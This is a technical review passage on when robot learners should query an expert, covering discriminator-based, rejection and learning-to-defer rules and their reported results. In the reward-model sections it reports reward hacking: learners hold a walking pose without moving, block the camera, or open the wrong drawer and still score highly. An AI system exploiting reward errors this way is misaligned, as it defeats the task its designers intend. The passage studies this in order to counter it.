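In the long-block task, if the robot's behaviour first looks wrong after step 31, the episode ends before the discriminator can give 50 high outputs in a row. Ablett and colleagues acknowledged this lag as a clear limitation and described the cut-off of 0.5 as "somewhat arbitrary". A higher cut-off might allow a smaller β and let the robot stop sooner when its behaviour is very unlike the expert's, but they tested only 0.5.

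### Is being unlike the expert the same as failing?

FIRE's argument depends on two assumptions that need checking. The first is that the discriminator is ideal, and so outputs more than 0.5 only when the learner departs from the expert. The second is that a departure is a sign of coming failure.

Ablett and colleagues introduced β because real discriminators are not ideal. A longer run of outputs averages out random errors but not consistent ones, such as classifying a whole corner of the table as non-expert because the demonstrations never went there.

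Even an ideal discriminator can give a high score to a step that the expert also takes, because by the density-ratio formula D exceeds 0.5 wherever the learner takes a step more often than the expert does. Suppose the delivery robot can pass a pillar safely on either side. If the expert goes left 80% of the time and the robot goes right 80% of the time, D is 0.8 for passing on the right. A rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would treat most of the robot's passes as early signs of failure.

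The link between difference and failure is therefore the weakest part of the argument, and recent failure detectors add a second check there. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) flags observations that are far from the demonstrations, then uses a vision-language model to discard harmless differences, such as a changed background. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raise an alarm only if the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

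Ablett and colleagues' combination needed only one of its signals to call the expert. Requiring two signals catches fewer failures but raises fewer false alarms. Suppose each of two scores independently catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of successes. Asking when either score is high catches 96% of failures, with false alarms on 19% of successes. Asking only when both are high catches 64%, with false alarms on 1%. The better choice depends on how harmful a failure is relative to the burden of a query.

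Failures can also look like expert behaviour until it is too late. A gripper that closes slightly off-centre may follow the expert's path closely until the object slips. Similarly, a robot on a wet floor may appear to match the expert until it slips, if the recorded state doesn't include the floor's wetness.

FIRE does use some information about performance. When an episode succeeds, FIRE adds the last step to the expert data even if the learner was in control, so successful end states always count as expert-like. The learner's earlier steps in that episode still count as non-expert.

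### What happens as the learner improves

A discriminator has less to detect as the learner improves. Suppose every expert step is good, while 60% of an early learner's steps are good and 40% lead to failure. The ideal discriminator outputs 0.6/1.6, or 0.38, for good steps and 1 for failing ones. Once 98% of the learner's steps are good, the output for good steps rises to 0.495. A small error in the discriminator can then push good steps over the cut-off.

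FIRE reduces this problem by keeping all the learner's past steps. If half the stored steps come from the early learner and half from the later one, 79% of them are good and the best output for a good step is 0.44. The old failures also remain available as examples, though some may be mistakes the current policy no longer makes.

Xu and Denil point out that once the learner behaves like the expert, a flexible discriminator can still reduce its loss by using irrelevant differences between their data, such as lighting. They tested this in a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a banana-shaped object. As training continued, an ordinary GAIL discriminator still classified its training demonstrations as expert, but increasingly rejected other demonstrations by the same expert. In a query rule, the same fault would cause more unnecessary queries as the learner became more competent.

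They argue that the mistake lies in treating all the learner's steps as bad examples. Some are successes, and their share grows as the learner improves. Their alternative is *positive-unlabeled learning*, which trains a classifier from known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. Let η be the share of successes in the learner's data, and let L(X) be the average loss from labelling the examples X as failures. The learner's data are a mixture, so

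L(learner's steps) = η L(successes) + (1 − η) L(failures).

Nobody has marked which of the learner's steps are successes, so the expert's steps stand in for them:

(1 − η) L(failures) = L(learner's steps) − η L(expert's steps).

The right-hand side uses only available data. A flexible network can overfit until this estimate falls below zero, which is impossible for the true loss, so Xu and Denil put a lower limit on the estimate.

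With η set to 0.5, the new discriminator accepted both sets of expert demonstrations and accepted more of the learner's steps as the policy improved. The learner came close to the expert at lifting. At stacking cubes, it beat ordinary GAIL by a wide margin but fell short of the best possible performance. The discriminator was very sensitive to η, classing everything as failure if it was too low and as success if it was too high. The true share changes during training, but Xu and Denil kept η fixed and left finding a better way to set it for future work.

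A version of FIRE could use this loss to move from "unlike the expert" towards "failing". It would still need the expert's demonstrations to represent all the ways of succeeding. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHIL*, write out a similar condition for a robot whose operator sometimes confirms that a task is complete:

P(confirmed | image) = q(image) × P(success | image),

where q is the chance that the operator confirms a real success. If q is the same for every image, a classifier trained on confirmations ranks images correctly. Otherwise the order can reverse. An image with an 80% chance of showing a success gets 0.4 if the operator confirms half of such successes, and so ranks below an image with a 50% chance whose successes the operator always confirms. Passing the pillar on the right is a success that the expert seldom demonstrates, so positive-unlabeled learning would probably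 still score it too harshly.

### Withholding unreliable rewards

A discriminator can also check a learned reward. If people have scored only some states, a reward model has to estimate the rest, and its estimates may be badly wrong in unfamiliar states. Xu and Denil show how learners can exploit these errors. A simulated walker earned high predicted rewards by holding a walking pose without moving. In a lifting task, a robot arm dropped the object but still earned a high reward because its gripper was out of the camera's view. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

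Their solution is to train a discriminator to tell the scored states from the learner's own, and to use the reward

r(s) if D(s) < 0.5, and 0 otherwise,

where r(s) is the reward model's estimate. (Their own scale is again reversed.) They train this discriminator with the positive-unlabeled loss too, because the reward model is reliable in many of the states that the learner visits. An ordinary discriminator rejected too many of these states, which made the rewards too low, while using no discriminator made them too high. With the positive-unlabeled version, the learner did about as well at lifting as one trained on the true reward, and it also learned to stack.

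Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning withholds rewards without querying an expert for them. Rewards in this method are never negative, so a withheld reward, which counts as zero, is the worst the learner can get. Suppose the delivery robot finds a quicker and equally safe route through an area that nobody has scored. It would get no reward there and would learn to return to the old route, although a single reward label could have shown that the new one was good.

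A version that queried would need an expert available throughout training and a way to choose among the withheld states, since thousands of them might be nearly identical. While waiting for an answer about a state, it could leave that state out of training to avoid wrongly teaching the learner that the state is worthless. After each batch of answers, the designer would retrain both models so that the newly labelled states counted as known. The choice of η would also become more important, because it affects how many states exceed the cut-off and therefore how often the learner queries the expert.

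*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to language models. A reward model compares pairs of answers, and the system forwards pairs with high uncertainty scores to a stronger, more expensive language model. Choosing pairs this way worked significantly better than forwarding random pairs at the same cost. Like the entropy score for images, the uncertainty score can miss confident mistakes.

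### Asking about apparent successes

*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) presents VICE-RAQ, which asks the user for reward labels during training. The user first supplies photographs of the finished task. A classifier learns to distinguish these from the states the robot visits, and the reward depends on the classifier's predicted probability that a state is a success. At fixed intervals, the system picks the state with the highest predicted probability of success since the last query and asks the user whether it is a success. If the user says yes, the system adds the image to the success examples. Otherwise nothing changes, because every state the robot visits already serves as a negative example.

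The selection rule targets failures that the classifier mistakes for successes. The learner seeks out states that the classifier rates highly, so a failure can mislead it badly if rated highly but does little harm otherwise. Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the states the classifier was least sure of, and report that this did not work very well. Many such states reveal little about what success looks like.

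They tested the method on a real robot arm, starting from 80 success images for each task. Pushing a mug onto a coaster took 25 queries and about 90 minutes, draping a cloth over a box took 50 queries and four hours, and putting a book on a shelf took 75 queries and three hours. The user labelled fewer than one in 200 of the states the robot visited. Success rates over ten trials were as follows:

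| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Queries, without using every visited state as a negative (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Every visited state as a negative, without queries (VICE) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Classifier trained once, without queries | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Queries raised the success rate from 0% to 100% with the mug and from 60% to 100% with the book, but were unnecessary for the cloth. The method that treats every visited state as a negative has the flaw Xu and Denil identified, because the robot's successes go into the negative set. The user's "yes" answers counteract this by adding some of these successes to the positive set as well.

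VICE-RAQ uses its score to choose which state to ask about, but not to decide whether to ask, so it is only part of a query rule. The user gets a question every 250 or 500 steps even if the classifier has stopped making mistakes. A threshold on predicted success would not fix this on its own, because a competent robot reaches many states that deserve a high score. The rule would also need to check whether the user has already labelled similar states.

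### Why learners find the errors in a reward model

A model's estimate of the reward is the true reward plus an error. A learner that searches for high estimates will find states where the true reward is high, but also states where the error is large and positive. The more effectively it searches, the more of these errors it finds. The model's accuracy on the original data offers limited protection against this, because training moves the learner away from that data.

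Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, analyse this for training that penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result of such training is

new frequency of an outcome ∝ old frequency × exp(reward/τ),

where a larger τ keeps the policy closer to where it started. Suppose 17% of a robot's attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one, and 69% achieve little. A reward model scores these outcomes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2. With τ = 0.5, training multiplies the frequency of opening either drawer by about 5.0 and that of the other attempts by 1.5. Once the shares again add up to 100%, the right drawer accounts for 33% and the wrong drawer for 27%. The error has nearly doubled in frequency along with success.

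Their experiments showed the same pattern. They trained a simulated robot to open a middle drawer, using a published reward model that scores attempts from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The reward model had seemed accurate before training because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But it scored a random success above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. On a physical robot, training with the same reward model raised wrong-drawer failures from 8% of trials to 24%.

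Luo and colleagues fixed the problem without asking anyone for labels, by rescoring each attempt on images showing the other objects back in their original places. Singh and colleagues' rule might also have exposed the problem, because wrong-drawer attempts scored almost as high as successes, so the learner would sometimes have asked for labels on them.

A learner can exploit a discriminator that controls the reward in the same way. If Xu and Denil's discriminator stopped training, the learner could earn reward from any state that the discriminator wrongly passed and the reward model overrated. FIRE is less vulnerable because its policy gains nothing by lowering D. Its discriminator still needs regular retraining, since the policy makes new kinds of mistakes as it changes.

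A model can sometimes be updated without new labels. For language models, *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrains the reward model on its existing labels, weighting each answer by the density ratio between the current policy and the original one. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) continually adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers, which made training faster. Neither method can correct errors that the existing labels contain no information about.

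EvoHIL does collect new labels. It retrains a success classifier on the operator's confirmations while the robot learns, but the operator volunteers them, so there is no query rule. In a candy-pushing task whose scene changed twice, the retrained classifier ended at about 96% agreement with the operator's labels, compared with 46% for one that was never updated, where chance is 50%. This was a single run, the test images were not kept separate from the training data, and the fixed classifier declined because the scene changed, so the result is weak evidence about whether a learner would exploit the classifier. To keep the classifier from reinforcing its own mistakes, Zhang and colleagues never use its predictions as positive labels, and they require each new version to pass an accuracy test before it can influence the reward.

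### Query rules since 2025

Query rules based on an expert-versus-learner discriminator appear to be rare in work from 2025 and 2026. Zhao and colleagues list the main scores that learner-gated methods use, including safety classifiers, disagreement between policies, combined estimates of novelty and risk, and signals from the policy's own action generator. None of these is a discriminator like FIRE's. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also compares the learner with the expert, but it scores a state by the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour in the expert's data.

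The recent method most similar to FIRE is probably *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025), which lets human operators share several robots. It matches a robot's whole attempt so far to each expert demonstration and uses the mismatch with the closest one as the score. A robot whose score passes the threshold joins a queue for the next free operator. As in FIRE, the threshold can change after missed failures and false alarms. Computing the score requires no examples of failure, but setting the threshold requires some successful attempts by the robot.

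Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% on four real tasks, where accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures. Their detailed results list 80% for hanging a mug on a holder and 94.5% for pouring marbles, so even perfect scores on the other two tasks would bring the average to only 93.7%. A simpler score based on the nearest expert states at a single moment reached 52% with the mug and 65% with the marbles, so comparing whole attempts clearly helped.

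ARMADA's remaining errors were similar to FIRE's. It raised a false alarm when the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug that it later hung successfully, and it reacted slowly to some failures that began early in an attempt.

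## Rejection models that predict poor handling

FIRE and ARMADA look for behaviour unlike the expert's and treat it as a sign of trouble. A rejection model instead directly estimates how likely the learner is to handle the current input badly. The idea comes from *classification with a reject option*, where a classifier can decline to label an input and pass it on, but incurs a fixed penalty for doing so. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for deciding when to decline.

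### Chow's rule

Let q be the cost of a query, e the cost of an error, and p(x) the probability that the learner's chosen action for input x is wrong. Acting alone costs p(x) × e on average. Asking costs q, if the expert is always right. Asking is therefore cheaper when

p(x) > q/e.

For the delivery robot, the query penalty q is 1 and the error penalty e is 10, so the threshold is 0.1. The robot errs on 30% of its courtyard decisions and 2% of its corridor decisions, so it should ask in the courtyard and act alone in the corridors. The threshold depends only on q and e. If e were 100, the threshold would fall to 0.01 and the robot should ask everywhere. If e were 3, the threshold would rise to 0.33 and the robot should never ask. The query penalty can also depend on the input, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). If q were 4 at night, the threshold would be 0.4 and the robot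 should stop asking in the courtyard until morning.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system rejects at each threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly below a value t adds queries on inputs where the learner errs with probability t, so each new query removes t errors on average. When the robot's threshold drops below 0.3, the query rate rises by 10 percentage points and the error rate falls by 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. When it drops below 0.02, the other 90% of decisions become queries and the error rate falls by another 1.8 points. These two reductions add up to the robot's whole error rate of 4.8%. A designer who knows p(x) can therefore predict the error rate at any threshold without labelling more data.

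### When confidence can stand in for the probability of error

Nobody knows p(x) exactly. The simplest estimate comes from the learner's own confidence. If a classifier gives its most likely label a probability of 0.95, the estimate is 0.05.

Chow's threshold works with such estimates if they are *calibrated*, meaning that the learner errs on 5% of the inputs where it estimates a 5% chance of error, and likewise for every other value. The expected cost of acting is then the estimate times e, so comparing it with q gives the best decision possible from the estimate alone. Without calibration, the threshold can fail badly. Suppose the robot's network correctly estimates a 2% chance of error in the corridors but underestimates it at 5% in the courtyard. Both estimates are below the threshold of 0.1, so the robot never asks, and its daily cost is 480 instead of 280.

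Moving the threshold to 0.03 would fix this example. But if the network also estimated an 8% chance of error in some glass-walled corridors where the true rate is 2%, any single threshold low enough to trigger queries in the courtyard would also trigger them in those corridors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that errors in the estimated probabilities make Chow's rule suboptimal, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This helps when the estimation errors differ between classes, but not when they vary within a class.

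A calibrated estimate can still be uninformative. A network that estimated a 4.8% chance of error on every decision would be perfectly calibrated for this robot, whose overall error rate is 4.8%, but the robot would never ask the expert.

A further problem with policies trained by reinforcement learning is that their action probabilities are not estimates of correctness. A policy may split its probability evenly between two equally safe ways around a pillar, or give nearly all of it to running past a coin it should collect.

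Language models' stated confidence has been unreliable too. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) tested three language models on four tasks, including medical diagnosis and household planning. They compared a threshold on the model's confidence with letting the model decide when to get help. Both methods were matched on how often they missed cases where help would have mattered. The confidence threshold called for less help on some combinations of task and model, and much more on others.

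### Training a separate rejection function

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold p(x) is on. A designer can therefore train a second model to make that one decision.

The training data are inputs marked with whether the learner handled them correctly. If the robot would have erred, a query costs 1 instead of 10 and saves 9. If the robot would have been right, a query wastes 1. Giving errors a weight of 9 and correct decisions a weight of 1 builds these costs into the training. The classifier with the lowest weighted loss asks when

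9 × p(x) > 1 × (1 − p(x)),

which simplifies to p(x) > 0.1, the same threshold as before.

A separate model can correct for the learner's overconfidence because it trains on the learner's mistakes. It can also use information the learner lacks, such as a weather report. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) distinguishes rejectors that are separate from the predictor, rejectors that depend on the predictor's output, and systems that integrate rejector and predictor in one model. A fully separate rejector can run before the learner computes anything. A rejector that uses the learner's output or internal features has more information, but designers must retrain it whenever the learner changes.

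### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the expert as perfect. *Learning to defer*, which David Madras and colleagues developed in 2018, includes the expert's performance in the calculation. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give its objective, which is to minimise the average of

(1 − r(x)) × (learner's loss) + r(x) × (expert's loss + query cost),

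where r(x) is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it acts. The best rule asks when the learner's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query.

Suppose the robot must pass through an unlit tunnel, where it errs on 40% of its decisions. A remote operator looking at the same dark images errs on 35%. Under Chow's rule the robot would ask, since its error rate of 0.4 is well above the threshold of 0.1. But the expected loss is 4 if it acts alone and 4.5 if it asks (3.5 from the operator's errors plus the penalty of 1 for asking), so the robot should go ahead without help, even though it finds these images hard.

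Where r(x) is 1, the objective excludes the learner's loss, so training can concentrate on the inputs that the learner will handle itself. Designers therefore often train the learner and the rejection function together.

Joint training is difficult because the objective jumps as r(x) switches from 0 to 1, so designers replace it with a smooth *surrogate* loss that gradient-based training can handle. According to Lin and colleagues, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 that common surrogates based on confidence can lead to the wrong learner and rejection function even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag's alternative, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) credits as the first consistent surrogate for the problem, adds "defer" to the list of classes. Each training example raises the score of its correct label, and also raises the score of "defer" if the expert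 answered that example correctly. The trained system asks the expert when "defer" scores higher than every ordinary label.

This method requires the expert's answer for each training example. That is practical for a hospital with thousands of past diagnoses, but a robot would need an expert's answers for the states it reaches by itself.

### SafeDAgger

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, applied a rejection model to control. Their method, SafeDAgger, adds a *safety policy* to DAgger. The safety policy predicts whether the learner's action is too far from the one the expert would choose, without asking the expert. The procedure is as follows:

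1. Record the expert driving and train a first driving policy on the recordings. Record a further set of examples for the safety policy.
2. Compare the driving policy's steering angle with the expert's on each recorded frame. Mark the frame unsafe if the squared difference exceeds 0.0025.
3. Train the safety policy to predict these marks from the driving policy's internal features.
4. Let the driving policy control the car, and give the expert control whenever the safety policy predicts "unsafe".
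5. Add only the frames predicted unsafe to the training data, with the expert's actions as labels. Retrain both policies and return to step 4.

The limit corresponds to a difference of 0.05 in steering angle, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose it so that roughly a fifth of the initial examples would count as unsafe. They argue that classifying frames as safe or unsafe is easier than steering, since the safety policy may only need to distinguish a crowded road from an empty one. In their sample frames, the safety policy tended to flag other cars and sharp bends.

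Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in a racing simulator, with seven tracks for training and three for testing. The expert was a program with access to the exact positions of all the cars, while the learner saw only camera images. A cloned policy could not drive well by itself, but it drove perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert was in control 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the driving policy no longer needed the expert. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same number of training examples, which they drew at random from the frames it had collected.

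Because a real driver needs time to take the wheel, Zhang and Cho also trained a safety policy to predict deviations one second ahead, and they report a similar trend.

The definition of "unsafe" covers steering but ignores braking, so a car that steered like the expert but failed to brake would count as safe. Like FIRE's discriminator, it also has the weakness of treating harmless differences from the expert as failures. If the safety policy picks the more probable of its two classes, the expert takes over only when the probability of an unsafe action exceeds 50%. By Chow's rule, that threshold is right when a query costs half as much as an error. With the delivery robot's costs, the threshold should be 10%.

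### PAINT

A robot that knocks an object off a table may have no way to get it back. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, call a state *irreversible* if the learner cannot get back to its starting states without outside help. Their method, PAINT, trains a classifier to recognise such states during reinforcement learning. When the classifier's reversibility score for the current state falls below 0.5, the learner asks a person to reset the scene.

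The person also supplies the classifier's training labels at each reset. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to locate the point where the run became irreversible. PAINT finds this point by binary search. It queries the person about the middle state, discards the half whose labels the answer settles, and repeats. A run of 1,000 states needs about 10 answers.

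The labels also help the learner avoid getting stuck. PAINT replaces the reward in an irreversible state with one lower than any the task can give. The learner would receive this reward at every later step, so it estimates a very low value for actions that lead to such states.

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks. In a maze with trenches that the learner could not climb out of, PAINT needed 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states. Placing a mug on a table took 80 resets and about 1,000 labels, while inserting a peg took 124 resets and about 2,100 labels. That is roughly one reset for every 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer during training. Earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many interventions. A running robot that could flip onto its back needed about 750 resets and 8,700 labels.

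In the maze, the classifier correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible, but it marked everywhere else as irreversible, including places the learner could easily have left. These errors helped here because they kept the learner away from areas it didn't need. If the goal later moved, the same errors would cause false alarms along the new route.

Missed cases are more serious. If the learner first meets an irreversible state late in training, the classifier may label it reversible, and the learner may then stay stuck for a long time before asking for help. In the mug and peg tasks, a scheduled reset every 200,000 or 100,000 steps limited this delay.

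### Asking before an error is final

PAINT asks for help after the damage is done. This is acceptable in training, where a reset lets the learner carry on, but in deployment it may be too late to be useful. Chow's rule cannot account for this difference, because it treats each decision as separate and weights every error equally. In sequential control, the benefit of asking is how much the expert's help now would improve the rest of the run.

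That benefit doesn't always rise with the risk of failure. Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of a flight of steps with a 30% chance of falling. A fall carries a penalty of 10 and a query a penalty of 1. The operator can prevent the fall, so asking avoids an expected penalty of 3. At the bottom of the steps with a broken wheel, the robot is certain to fail its delivery, but asking doesn't help if the operator can only steer. A threshold on the risk of failure would favour asking at the bottom. More generally, Lin and colleagues point out that thresholding risk is optimal only if the advantage of intervening always rises with risk.

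In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested step-by-step deferral in tasks where one wrong action can ruin the run. The learner was a cheap language model doing household tasks in a text-based simulation, and the expert was a more expensive model. The score was the average of −log p over the tokens in the learner's proposed action, where p is the probability the learner gave each token. They set the threshold to produce about five queries per run.

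With one pair of models, the cheap model alone succeeded on 68.3% of runs and the expensive model alone on 78.3%. With the query rule, success was 80.8%, although the expensive model made only about 15% of the decisions. The rule roughly matched the expensive model, since the 2.5-point difference between them is small relative to the uncertainty in the figures. Asking the expensive model at random gave 77.0%, so most of the gain over the cheap model came from having a stronger model make some of the decisions, regardless of which ones.

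The timing of the queries suggests why the score added so little. In the household tasks, queries clustered late in the runs. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the cheap model becomes more uncertain the further it gets into a failing run. Its uncertainty therefore partly results from earlier mistakes, and a query would have been most useful before those mistakes. In a grid world, some queries also clustered early, which they attribute to difficult starting positions.

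Other methods also consider when to hand over. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* describes a 2023 method by Shalmali Joshi and colleagues that treats deferral as a reinforcement learning problem and uses a learned model of how the situation will develop. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) considers a single handover, after which the expert completes the rest of the sequence. The method treats each possible handover point as a different expert and learns which to choose. Neighbouring points lead to nearly the same result, so allowing a handover at every position may add little, and the designer can limit the choice to a few.

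### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

The learner-gated rule from Cai and colleagues, which reached 82% success in the driving simulator, is called the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM). It trains a network Q(s, a) to predict whether a watching expert would step in if the learner took action a in state s. In reinforcement learning, Q usually stands for the total future reward from an action, but here a high value means the expert would be likely to step in.

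The training data are states where the expert has acted. For each one, AIM sets up to two targets:

- The expert's own action gets a target of −1, since an expert would not interrupt it.
- The learner's current action gets a target of +1 if its squared distance from the expert's action exceeds a limit ε.

A learner action within the limit gets no target, but the network should still give it a low value because it is close to an action with a target of −1. AIM sets ε to the average squared distance between the two policies' actions.

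These targets change with the learner, because AIM stores the expert's actions and can compare them with the latest policy's actions at any time without another query. Once the learner has mastered a bend, the target there is no longer +1. If it keeps making the same mistake, the target stays at +1 however often it has visited the state. A novelty score would fall with repeated visits in both cases.

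This reuse is risky because the driving policy trains on the same states. A flexible policy could match the expert on every stored state but still make mistakes in similar ones, and the targets would then overstate the driving policy's competence. SafeDAgger's extra examples for the safety policy offer some protection, at least while the driving policy has not trained on them.

The targets cover only states where the expert has acted. To extend the warnings to other states, AIM adds a *temporal-difference* loss, which compares the value of each step with the value of the next:

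(Q(s, a) − γ × max Q(s′, a′))².

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions a′ available there, and γ is 0.99. If the highest value in the next state is 1, the loss pulls the current value towards 0.99. It pulls the value one step earlier towards 0.98, and the value ten steps before the danger towards about 0.90. A learner heading for a roadblock can therefore get a warning before its own action differs from the expert's.

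The maximum makes these warnings cautious because it uses the action with the worst prediction in the next state, even if the learner would never choose that action. On a road, some steering action nearly always leads to trouble. The −1 targets counteract this caution wherever the expert has driven.

AIM gets its initial data from two runs in which an expert watches and steps in when needed. The learner then asks the expert for help whenever Q for its proposed action exceeds a threshold. AIM sets this threshold from the Q values on the learner's own recent states. The expert keeps control until the learner's proposed action is again within ε of the expert's.

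One of the earlier rules that AIM beat in the driving test was ThriftyDAgger, which combines novelty with estimated risk. Cai and colleagues also removed or changed parts of AIM and tested each version on new roads, with the same budget of 2,000 expert steps:

| Method | Success | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| AIM | 82% | 91% |
| AIM with the ±1 targets used as rewards | 61% | 82% |
| AIM without the temporal-difference loss | 57% | 75% |
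| ThriftyDAgger | 58% | 73% |

Without the temporal-difference loss, AIM did no better than ThriftyDAgger, so the ±1 targets alone do not explain its advantage. The ability to warn in advance seems essential. Cai and colleagues do not report how much the results varied for the two altered versions, but the differences of 21 and 25 points are large compared with the spread of 6 points across AIM's five training runs.

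AIM also needed less help in the grid world of rooms and doors, reaching 63% success with about 400 expert steps, while ThriftyDAgger reached 42% with 2,000. To see where each method queried the expert, Cai and colleagues built a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, AIM queried the expert only near these obstacles. After 4,000, it no longer queried at all, while ThriftyDAgger still did so near the cones.

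In a further test, new policies trained by cloning only the expert actions that AIM had requested did about as well as policies trained on data from a human-gated method, in which the expert watched throughout. AIM therefore seems to have selected informative moments about as well as a constant observer.

However, that observer was a neural network that stepped in whenever the two actions differed by more than ε, the same condition AIM uses to assign its +1 targets. A person might step in late, tolerate a different but safe route, or react to something the action difference doesn't capture. AIM might predict such a person's interventions less accurately, and Cai and colleagues list the lack of human experiments as a limitation.

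### Where the labels come from

A rejection model can learn only from inputs where an expert or an outcome has shown whether the learner failed. SafeDAgger and AIM need the expert's action, and PAINT needs a person to judge which states are irreversible. Piatrashyn and colleagues had no correct answers for the steps of their household tasks. To choose a score, they had another language model judge 2,411 steps, and it marked 856 as mistakes. Any errors it made affected which score they chose.

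The query rule also affects which labels the rejection model gets. Suppose the model wrongly gives a wet corridor a low score. The robot doesn't ask there, so no expert supplies a label that could correct the model. A crash would reveal the problem, but a slow or clumsy delivery might not. Asking can also hide information, because if the operator takes over and gets the robot through safely, nobody learns whether the robot would have managed by itself. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that a forecaster can avoid this problem if the outcome is always revealed, because its own prediction can then be scored even when an expert's answer replaced it. In control, the expert's action changes the outcome, so the outcome doesn't show how the robot's own action would have turned out.

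Kiyani and colleagues address the missing labels by occasionally asking at random. Their system always asks when the score is above the threshold, and still asks with a small probability μ when it is below. Each label from below the threshold gets a weight of 1/μ to make up for similar cases where the system didn't ask. With scores learned from these labels, the system asked for help less often than the language models did using their own judgement, at the same rate of missed cases. This held for all twelve combinations of task and model when the score used only a numerical representation of the input.

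Random queries are wasteful when errors are rare. If the delivery robot asked on 5% of its corridor decisions, it would make 45 extra queries a day and find about one error. The queries would add 45 to the robot's total penalty and prevent errors that would have added 9.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the rate of missed cases stays close to a chosen target, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With μ at 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin in their bound stays above 10 percentage points until the robot has met about 70,000 cases where help would have mattered. At 48 such cases a day, that would take four years. In their experiments, the rate settled near the target within each data set, so the bound is probably very pessimistic.

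Random queries also cannot provide labels for places the robot has never been. When the robot first enters a loading bay, a rejection model trained in the corridors and the courtyard has no examples of success or failure there, and its score may be low just because the bay's smooth floor resembles a corridor's.

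## Unfamiliar inputs and badly handled inputs

A domain discriminator would flag the loading bay as new even if a rejection model gave it a low score. In the corridors, the rejection model is more useful because it can learn from the places where the robot keeps failing. The discriminator's output is low in every familiar place, including those.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, give the two targets separate names. An input is *out-of-distribution* if it does not come from the same distribution as the training data, and *out-of-model-scope* if the model gets it wrong. The first property depends on the data and the second on the particular model. Combining them gives four cases:

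| | Handled well | Handled badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Neither score should trigger a query | The discriminator misses it; a rejection model can catch it after similar failures |
| **Unfamiliar** | The discriminator raises a false alarm; a rejection model may avoid one | The discriminator catches it; a rejection model is unreliable without similar failures |

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can be a poor detector of errors. When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% after moderate brightening and 37.9% after strong brightening. Suppose a detector perfectly separates 1,000 originals from 1,000 moderately brightened copies and rejects all the copies. It rejects 804 images that the classifier would have labelled correctly, so about four in five rejections are false alarms. It also accepts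 63 originals that the classifier gets wrong, which are about a quarter of all the errors.

These false alarms cannot occur when the unfamiliar input belongs to a class the classifier doesn't know, since a classifier for cats and dogs is always wrong about a frog. But they are common in control, because a robot can often drive safely past an object it has never seen.

In medical imaging, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) similarly found that scores based on a network's features were better at detecting unfamiliar images, while scores based on its confidence were better at detecting its errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the two as complementary in a system that finds the runway during landing, and adds a third check on whether the aircraft is operating in the conditions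 its designers specified.

### The glass door and the kerbs

Suppose now that all 18 of the delivery robot's daily corridor errors happen at one glass door, which it passes 20 times a day. All 30 courtyard errors happen at kerbs, which it crosses 30 times a day and always gets wrong. Everywhere else it makes no errors. With a penalty of 10 for an error and 1 for a query, the daily losses are as follows:

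| Rule | Queries | Remaining errors | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 48 | 480 |
| Ask everywhere in the courtyard | 100 | 18 | 280 |
| Ask only at the door and the kerbs | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Ask at random on 10% of decisions | 100 | 43.2 on average | 532 |
| Always ask | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

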